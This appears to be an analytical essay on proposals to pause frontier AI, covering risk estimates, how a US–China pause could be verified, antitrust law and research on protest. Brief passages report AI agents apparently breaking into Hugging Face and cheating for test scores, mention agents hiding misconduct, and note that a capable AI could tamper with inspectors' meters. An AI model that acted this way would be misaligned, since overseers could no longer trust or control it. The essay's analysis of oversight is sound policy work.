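The Harvard audience's median was about ten times the researchers', probably in large part because people who are already worried go to events about AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the estimates of experts on the subject and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, also differ about tenfold. Researchers' answers to the 2023 question ranged from 0% to 100%. The same paper reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10% to that question. Their answers varied much less than people's, but the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence.

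*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the experts it surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Campaigners could take this to mean that experts would worry more if they knew more, but it could equally mean that people who find the danger implausible don't spend time reading about it.

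How much the spread in risk estimates matters depends on how many deaths the delayed AI would have prevented. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% couldn't support that delay even if it removed all of the risk. If the next models would prevent only 1% of deaths, that person and someone who puts the risk at 5% could both support a pause.

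### Findings that would move each side

The dispute about timing may be the easiest to settle. Anthropic could disclose how much computing power its researchers use for experiments. If that amount has grown at only its usual rate, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation fails, and if it has grown twice as fast, the AI Futures Project should move its forecast dates later. METR could also repeat its study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Tadepalli points out that DeepMind has recently caught up in public models, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. That would be odd if AI's help with research now decided which company leads.

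Five of the six methods predict a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the sixth predicts one by mid-2028. If none exists by 2029, the forecasters will have been badly wrong. If one does appear, people who think superintelligence needs data from outside AI research will still want to see whether it soon surpasses experts in other fields.

METR wants companies to log incidents like July's and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, to find out what drove the agents and how their training produced it. If investigators traced the cheating to a particular reward in training, and the behaviour stayed away in stronger models after OpenAI removed that reward, the sceptics' view of the break-in as an engineering fault would look right. The marchers' case would be stronger if agents seized access during ordinary work, with no test score to gain, or regularly deceived people.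 A long period without incidents would reassure people only if they could still trust the models' written reasoning, because an agent that hides its misconduct well looks the same as one that behaves.

A detailed account of how a loss of control could lead to extinction would probably change more minds than another survey, since each side already has a figure it prefers. If the account were specific enough for biologists and security experts to find any step that fails, both sides could argue about those steps instead of the figures.

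Some people would not change their minds whatever the findings. Even years of good behaviour would not satisfy Stop AI, and Trump could accept everything METR found and still object that slowing down would help China.

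## Whether a pause could be checked and kept, above all with China

Trump's objection that slowing down would help China holds only if China would refuse to stop or could secretly carry on. Inspectors would probably catch a very large secret training run if both countries opened their data centres and accounted for their AI chips. They would find it much harder to catch small runs, or research that needs few chips. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, five days after the protesters asked them for a treaty, and announced nothing that would require such inspections.

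### What a pause would have to define

A pause needs a rule that tells companies which training runs to stop. The easiest thing to measure is computation. For a language model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, training takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. An agreement could ban runs above 10^26, for example, and inspectors could estimate the size of a run from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they worked.

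A company could get around such a limit by splitting one run into several or by training an existing model further, so the rule would have to count all the computation behind a model, including what went into its predecessors. Better methods would also weaken the limit. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, after two years a run at the limit would achieve what once took nine times as much computation.

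The parties could instead restrict what models are able to do, which is closer to what people fear. But testers can only measure a model's abilities after it is built, so a company might break the rule without knowing it until testing.

They would also have to agree on who checks compliance. American companies might accept a private evaluator such as METR, which already works inside some of them. China has little reason to trust an American non-profit's word about American labs, so a treaty would need inspectors from both countries or from an international body.

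Finally, they would have to decide what follows a breach. In the worked game, the honest side starts racing again, which deters cheating if that side catches more than half of violations. Real evidence would be less clear. Suppose inspectors visit 200 honest data centres a year and 2% of them look suspicious. If any one of those four false alarms could end the pause, it would almost certainly collapse within 12 months. A workable agreement would first give the accused country a chance to explain and require it to shut the disputed site during a second inspection.

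### The coordinated-pausing scheme of 2023

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published an early detailed scheme in September 2023. *Coordinated Pausing* has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
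3. The developer or an auditor tells the other developers, who do the same.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Companies could take part voluntarily, sign an agreement, or all use one auditor whose findings would trigger a pause. Or a law could compel them to take part. The scheme is stricter than Trazzi's demand in one way, because it also restricts some models people already use.

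Alaga and Schuett left open the hardest questions, which are what test result would trigger a pause and how alike two models must be to count as "similar". They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but nobody has defined "sufficiently", which makes the statement easy to agree with.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to testing the scheme. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, much as the second and fourth steps require. But Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, and no rival is known to have paused work on similar models. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI's own policy commits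 it to pause, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. If a company alone decides whether an incident has reached that level, it can avoid a pause by not making the decision.

More recent proposals rely less on companies' tests and more on governments' control of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit large-scale training. Countries would declare their clusters of AI chips and accept continuous on-site checks of how they use them. The technical report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how well such checks might work.

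### What each check can detect

#### Chip counts

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, but perhaps 40% of that in practice. A secret run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 2.9 million chip-days. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

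| Hidden H100 chips | Time to finish the run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

Inspectors could tolerate losing track of 1,000 of these chips, but 10,000 would be enough for a frontier training run in under ten months. Newer chips would take less time.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secret data centres as difficult to find and recommends tracking chips instead. Inspectors could start with a factory's production records, then look for each chip's serial number where its owner says it is. Chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China would be harder to track than chips that Nvidia exports, because foreign governments have no records of Huawei's domestic sales. China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories.

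A count would miss chips that smugglers moved before it began. The parties would also have to agree on what an AI chip is, since a graphics card for video games can do some of the same work. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips were being used for.

#### Data-centre inspections

Companies would keep running their existing models during a pause, so the AI chips in their data centres would still be busy. Inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from inference, which is running a finished model for users.

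To help them do this, the draft treaty would restrict the connections between chips. During training, groups of chips have to keep sharing corrections to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange would take about four and a half hours over a link of one gigabit per second, and 100,000 exchanges would take about 50 years. The same link could carry about 30,000 chatbot answers a second. A slow enough connection would therefore stop this kind of training without interrupting a chatbot.

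A cheat could try to train a model with fewer exchanges between groups of chips. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained a small language model on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with about the same results. If that worked for a model with a trillion parameters, the exchanges would take about five weeks instead of 50 years. Inspectors would have to adjust their limits to account for such methods.

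Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model produces huge numbers of answers, which are then scored, and much of that work looks like serving customers. Inspections that mainly caught older kinds of training would therefore push labs towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to do.

Inspectors can more easily tell AI from other computing. AI usually works with less precise numbers than a weather simulation does. The draft treaty would therefore restrict the precision of chips that their owners say are not for AI.

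#### Power and heat

A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines, and its heat is hard to hide. But a large power supply doesn't prove that a site is training AI, because aluminium smelters and ordinary data centres have one too. A site with 10,000 chips uses only as much power as a large factory. According to the draft treaty's notes, measurements from outside a data centre would probably give only "some clues" about what is happening inside.

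Power readings are more useful at a site inspectors already know about, where they can help distinguish training from running a chatbot. Training makes thousands of chips compute and communicate in step, often for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. An operator could hide the training pattern by giving the chips useless work between steps, but this would waste electricity and slow the run.

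#### Reports by insiders

Employees may know about research that uses too few chips for any meter to detect. They could also reveal a secret data centre or a false declaration. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests a programme for whistleblowers and an outside body with the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings.

Exposing a secret project may not take many informants. If 70 people work on it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is just over 50%. But their decisions would not be independent, because a government could choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. In China, passing state secrets to foreigners can carry the death penalty, and American employees could also go to prison if their project was classified. Insiders would therefore be more likely to expose a cheating company than a cheating government.

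| Check | What it detects best | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Large numbers of missing chips | Smuggled chips; what declared chips are doing |
| Data-centre inspections | Ordinary large-scale training at known sites | Training that needs little communication or looks like inference |
| Power and heat | Very large sites | Smaller sites; the purpose of the computing |
| Insiders | Secret research and false declarations | Government projects with loyal or frightened staff |

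The checks would work better together. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one would detect it is about 66%. That would be enough to deter cheating in the worked game, but it would fall just short if cheating gave a lasting lead.

AI might make all of these checks less reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build monitoring that a highly capable AI can't defeat. For example, an AI able to find unknown flaws in software might tamper with the inspectors' meters. This is a reason to install the meters while models are weaker, and it supports Grace's case for pausing early.

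### What made the 1987 missile treaty checkable

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The complete ban made checking easier, because even one banned missile found after the deadline was a violation. With a limit of 500, inspectors would have had to count them all. Each country also declared where its missiles were and let the other's inspectors visit at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

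The hardest case was a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, that made a legal long-range missile, part of which looked much like part of a banned one. American inspectors lived near the factory for 13 years and could X-ray what came out. Chips pose a similar problem, because the same chip can do legal or illegal work. But a missile's type is fixed when it leaves the factory, while a chip can serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, so an inspector would have to watch it all the time.

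The closest equivalent to the missile treaty would be a ban on owning large clusters of AI chips. The draft treaty's notes discuss this approach, which would remove the need to check what the chips are being used for. But companies would still need those chips during a pause to keep their chatbots running. Letting people keep using chatbots makes a pause more popular but also harder to verify.

The missile treaty also shows how slowly governments can respond to a breach. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI advances from today's models to superintelligence in less than five years.

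### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi had already met twice in 2026 before their meeting in Shenzhen. Just before their September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). They nevertheless set up regular talks about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought such steps could stop disputes from escalating.

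Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name makes the talks sound closer to the protesters' demand than they are. The Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue" in its announcement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one.

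According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the incident channel still had no publicly named staff and no stated procedure for responding to an alert.

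After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress AI, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reports that Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to develop guardrails together.

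Bessent described a more specific agreement on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a similar agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement would stop a country from training the most powerful model it could.

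China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The leaders also agreed to write an action plan for the overall relationship, and that plan might eventually include AI.

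The protesters did not get their treaty, but the talks and the incident channel could help if the two governments ever negotiate one, because the governments would need common tests and somebody to call about a suspicious data centre. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's reasons to agree and to cheat

Chinese officials have supported cooperation on AI safety without proposing a limit on training. In July the foreign ministry said China was willing to carry out what the Chinese and US leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). In September, according to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent AI's "misuse and abuse" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). A government worried about misuse might restrict who uses a model,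 but it would have little reason to stop building one unless it also worried about losing control of the model itself.

#### Computing power

On 6 November, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not the total computing power of China and the United States.

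The American lead in AI gives China a reason to agree to a pause, because a country that expects to lose a race gains more from stopping it than one that expects to win. But a pause would also preserve that lead, and Chinese leaders might suspect that this was its purpose. They would probably be more interested if they thought superintelligence could escape anyone's control, because then an American victory would endanger China even if the American government meant no harm.

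The gap also makes cheating slower. A run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months, if the chips were otherwise equally suitable. If inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering a secret run in any month, they would have about a 51% chance of catching the 14-month run. China could shorten that time by linking several data centres, but it would have more sites to hide.

This advantage would shrink if China kept making chips during the pause. If its capacity doubled every year and America's stayed the same, a data centre with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity would catch up in just under four years. China could then leave the agreement in a much better position than when it joined. To prevent this, a long pause would have to restrict new data centres as well as training, or America would have to keep building too.

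On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips unresolved. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

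Chip controls help enforce a pause as long as China depends on foreign chips, because they limit the chips a secret project could use. They also encourage China to make chips that outsiders can't count. The United States could offer to relax the controls if China accepted inspections, and China would lose that benefit if it cheated. But Bessent says American labs must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he would be unlikely to support that trade.

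#### Distillation

Chinese companies can partly make up for having fewer chips by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard method during talks in July.

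The importance of distillation is also in dispute. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, the claim that China would race ahead during an American pause is weaker. Chinese companies could learn from the models Americans had already released until they had nearly caught up, but then they would have no stronger model to copy and would have to advance with their own research and fewer chips. If distillation is only one factor in their progress, they would slow down less.

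The same evidence makes China look less trustworthy as a partner. American negotiators are likely to ask why companies that ignored OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would respect a treaty. But a company's breach of another company's terms is weak evidence of whether its government would break an agreement it had signed, especially one with inspectors.

Distillation would be hard for those inspectors to detect, because it takes much less computation than training a similar model from scratch and the requests for answers look like ordinary use. This matters less for safety than for business, since a copy is usually no more capable than the original. Some distillation would therefore be tolerable if an agreement was meant only to prevent superintelligence, but not if it promised to preserve America's commercial lead.

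### Whether American law lets companies pause together

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. A conditional pause could look like such an agreement, because customers would get new models later than if the companies competed. But the subscribers would have to prove that the companies had made one. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by companies is not enough by itself, since each may have acted for its own reasons. Amodei and Altman have both said they want AI to advance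 more slowly, but their companies have kept training stronger models and have disagreed in public about how to measure a slowdown.

If the companies agreed to pause, they could not defend the agreement against an antitrust challenge just by arguing that competition is dangerous. In the 1970s, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheaper work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies might distinguish their case by arguing that they were setting a safety standard and would still compete on price and quality. That argument would be harder to make for a complete halt.

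Stop the AI Race's original demand therefore carries more legal risk than its later one. If the chief executives exchanged promises in public, a court could treat them as an offer and acceptance. The self-ratifying version, in which the last signature starts the pause, looks even more like a contract. Under a treaty, the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private deal. They can also jointly ask the government for such a law, because courts generally protect joint petitions from antitrust claims. That protection probably covers the July statement, which included a request for the federal government's help.

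Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. A waiver would let companies compare dangerous test results or plan a pause without fear of a lawsuit. The largest companies could also use safety as an excuse to delay products or keep prices high, which critics of regulation already suspect them of wanting to do.

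When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to challenge it. That would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit, but customers could still sue. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests having an independent auditor pass warnings between developers, so that they need less direct contact. The auditor could tell OpenAI that a rival's model had failed a test without revealing the rival's plans. But if the companies had agreed to stop whenever they received such a warning, a court could still examine that agreement.

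## Whether protest changes policy, and what arrests and violence do to it

Even if inspectors could verify a pause, governments would still have to agree to it, and the marchers hope to persuade them. Studies of larger American movements suggest that protest can shift votes and recruit activists, though the best-known estimates rest on a disputed method. Voters and politicians have moved towards some of what the protesters want on AI, but there is little evidence that marches caused the shift.

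### Research on earlier movements

#### The Tea Party rallies

A protest's effect is hard to measure because people protest most where many of their neighbours already agree with them. A district with a big rally might have voted the same way without one. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) therefore used rain, which changes the size of a crowd without changing anyone's politics.

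On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing US taxes, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in 542 counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people came. Researchers compared counties where it rained that day with counties where it didn't but where rain in April was equally likely. Rain cut attendance by an average of about 96 people per county across 2,758 counties, most of which had no rally.

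Where the 2009 rallies stayed dry, the Tea Party did better for at least 18 months. When an extra 0.1% of a county's population protested, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections rose by 1.9 percentage points. Just before that election, people in dry districts were about six percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, compared with an average of 12%. Their representatives in Congress voted more conservatively. A dry rally in 2009 also roughly doubled local turnout at the next year's rally.

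The statistician Andrew Gelman distrusts the method. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), he suggests that the study has something like five or ten independent observations instead of 2,758, because neighbouring counties share their weather. The researchers had partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis with rainfall from other days between 1980 and 2008. None of those days produced an overall effect as large. Neighbouring counties shared their weather on those days too, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

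That check doesn't rule out that rain affected politics in some way other than by shrinking the rallies. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, lists 194 possible problems of this kind in studies that use weather, and concludes that such effects could plausibly be large enough to overturn many published results. The 1.9-point figure is therefore much less certain than the idea that the rallies helped the movement grow. Gelman accepts that idea without relying on the rain. He thinks protests work mainly by energising people who already sympathise, who then write to Congress, run for office and argue with their relatives.

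Even if the estimate is right, it implies a very small effect for crowds the size of Trazzi's. San Francisco has about 830,000 residents, so 0.1% of the city is about 830 people, and the March crowd of 150 to 200 would correspond to a shift of less than half a point. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican, but neither main party is campaigning for a pause, so no party would clearly gain from that shift.

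The Tea Party is a more encouraging example for Stop AI, which wants to bring 3.5% of Americans into peaceful protest. The Tea Party's 2009 rallies drew between 0.14% and 0.26% of the population. If they changed how Congress voted, a movement can have influence long before it reaches 3.5%.

#### Civil rights protests

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, when both peaceful and violent protests were common enough to compare. It found that counties near non-violent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6% to 2.5% more of the vote. Violent protests had the opposite effect. In April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., 137 violent protests broke out. Wasow used rainfall to estimate that they moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

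Wasow then simulated that year's presidential election 10,000 times without the violence. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, lost the real election to Richard Nixon but won about 75% of the simulations. That result depends on the rainfall estimate, so it has the same weakness as the Tea Party study. As a check, Wasow looked at rain later in April, when few protests took place, and found no link with the vote. The estimate for non-violent protest is more reliable because it comes from comparing counties over time, not from rainfall.

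Much of the protests' effect on voters seems to have come through newspaper coverage, since few voters saw a protest themselves. A rise in non-violent protest predicted more front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights the next day, while violent protest predicted headlines and speeches about riots. Activists could therefore influence what the country discussed, but violence shifted the discussion from their demands to public order.

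Many of the protesters Wasow counts as non-violent broke the law, for example by sitting at segregated lunch counters, so his work is not evidence against civil disobedience. By the same standard, Stop AI's blockades would also count as non-violent. But the civil rights movement gained particular sympathy when police or white mobs attacked peaceful people, whereas police generally made arrests calmly at the 2026 AI protests. Viewers can also more easily see why someone would defy segregation at a lunch counter than why someone would block an office door.

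#### Experiments on extreme tactics

Experiments avoid the problem of weather by randomly assigning people different descriptions of a protest. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reported six such experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. People supported a movement less if its members blocked highways or vandalised property. This held for left-wing and right-wing causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants tended to think the extreme actions immoral and so identified less with the protesters. The dilemma is that those actions also attract publicity and put pressure on institutions.

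A disruptive group might still help its more moderate allies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this on 2,772 people in two experiments (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). In the first experiment, everyone read about two animal rights groups. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The description of the second group was the same for everyone.

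| Group | Average support when the first group was peaceful | Average support when the first group was extreme |
|---|---|---|
| First group, whose tactics varied | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Second group, always moderate | 5.01 | 5.25 |

The extreme group lost about four times as much support as its moderate ally gained. A second experiment, on climate groups, also found a small gain for the moderates. Only the extreme group's tactics reliably produced this gain; a more radical demand did little. On this evidence, Stop AI's blockades might make Trazzi's proposed pause look more reasonable, but its call for a permanent ban would not.

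Participants in these experiments could easily tell the groups apart because they had just read about each under its own name. Outside the experiments, people confuse Stop the AI Race, Stop AI and PauseAI. Simpson and colleagues warn that a movement's opponents may deliberately link moderates with radicals, which could cancel the benefit.

People can also dislike protesters without turning against their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which people thought disruptive climate activists were immoral and supported them less. But Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that support for climate policies did not fall across three surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and near the end of a wave of road and oil-terminal blockades. The survey result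 matters more for a group that puts getting a treaty ahead of being liked.

### Which messages about AI persuade people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about the risks of AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Warnings about jobs did best, followed by warnings about children. Warnings about extinction or other existential risks did worst overall.

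This is awkward for marchers who mainly fear extinction, but it doesn't show that a march about jobs would draw a bigger crowd. The respondents compared messages on a screen and didn't have to attend a march. In the researchers' focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A later set of focus groups suggests that people find the risk of extinction easier to believe once they hear that something has already gone wrong. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. In the first round, participants heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. In the second, they heard instead how OpenAI's agents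 had broken into Hugging Face. Most hadn't known about the break-in, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering.

The researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not explain the whole effect, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. Still, the groups suggest that Trazzi's habit of citing the chief executives works best on people who already lean toward his view. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits America set for itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement, a finding directly relevant to the November marches.

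Neither study measured the effect of a protest. The closest comparison with AI may be the 1990s campaign against genetically modified crops. *Go Mobilize*, a forum essay on the lessons of that campaign, argues that small protests can win far more press coverage than their size would suggest, and that sudden "trigger events" turned European opinion towards regulation. By that reasoning, the July break-in could help the marchers more than another hundred people on the street would, provided they are ready to explain what it means.

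### What polls show

#### A pause

About two thirds of Americans favour a pause when a pollster describes one, but far fewer choose it when the alternative is safety rules.

| Poll | Who answered | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
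| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | American adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two thirds for |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same 1,007 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
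| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for |

The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns for limits on AI, so its poll deserves some caution, but Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives almost the same figure. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains that such figures can mislead because many people who choose a ban over no rules would rather have rules without a ban. The same survey found 82% agreeing that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to what Trazzi was asking for by November.

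None of these questions describes a conditional pause, so a respondent would answer "yes" to most of them whether they want America to stop only if China does or regardless of what China does.

Polls show no sign that marches have made a pause more popular. Support was 67% in the summer of 2025, before Stop the AI Race's first march, and 68% in the September 2026 poll reported by Common Dreams. The two questions differ, so comparing them could miss a modest change in opinion.

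*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a better comparison. The center asked about 1,300 adults the same questions twice. The first survey ended on 20 March, the day before the group's first march, and the second ended on 19 July, eight days after its second march. Views on regulating AI hardly changed. Surveys of that size could miss a change of less than about four points, and a few hundred people marching in San Francisco could not be expected to move national opinion that far.

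#### Data centres

Opinion did change on data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition among Americans to a new one in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, while support fell from 21% to 14%. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that 65% opposed a new local data centre "to support artificial intelligence". A Gallup survey released in May put opposition at 70%, according to a Miami Herald opinion piece.

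Support for banning data centres also depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred a local ban over allowing data centres with no AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the data centres came with safety requirements and job protections, 47% would allow them and 38% would ban them. So the opposition seems to be partly about how companies run AI, as well as about power lines and water.

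#### From opinion to votes in Congress

Politicians have been slower to support a pause than their voters. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates were asked in August whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders' call for chief executives to stop building machines that humans can't control, and only one answered directly.

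Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Stop the AI Race's marches for a treaty came ten weeks later, so they could not have given Sanders and Casar the idea of one. The bill may have influenced the marchers instead, or both may have drawn on the same older proposals.

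### Whether protest played a part in the changes of 2026

Protest probably contributed to a decision if the decision-makers mention it, or if similar places without protests decided differently. A new policy that follows a march is weak evidence that the march contributed, especially in a year when AI was in the news almost every day.

#### The data-centre ballots

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Monterey Park in California had approved a permanent ban in June, and the Miami Herald piece says it is believed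 to be the first city to do so by popular vote.

Local campaigning almost certainly helped here, because measures like these reach a ballot only if residents gather signatures or persuade officials to hold a vote. But that doesn't show that street protest won the votes. By July, about four in five Americans with an opinion on a data centre in their area were opposed, so the industry would probably have lost most of the votes even if nobody had marched. Campaigners also tend to choose places where they expect to win.

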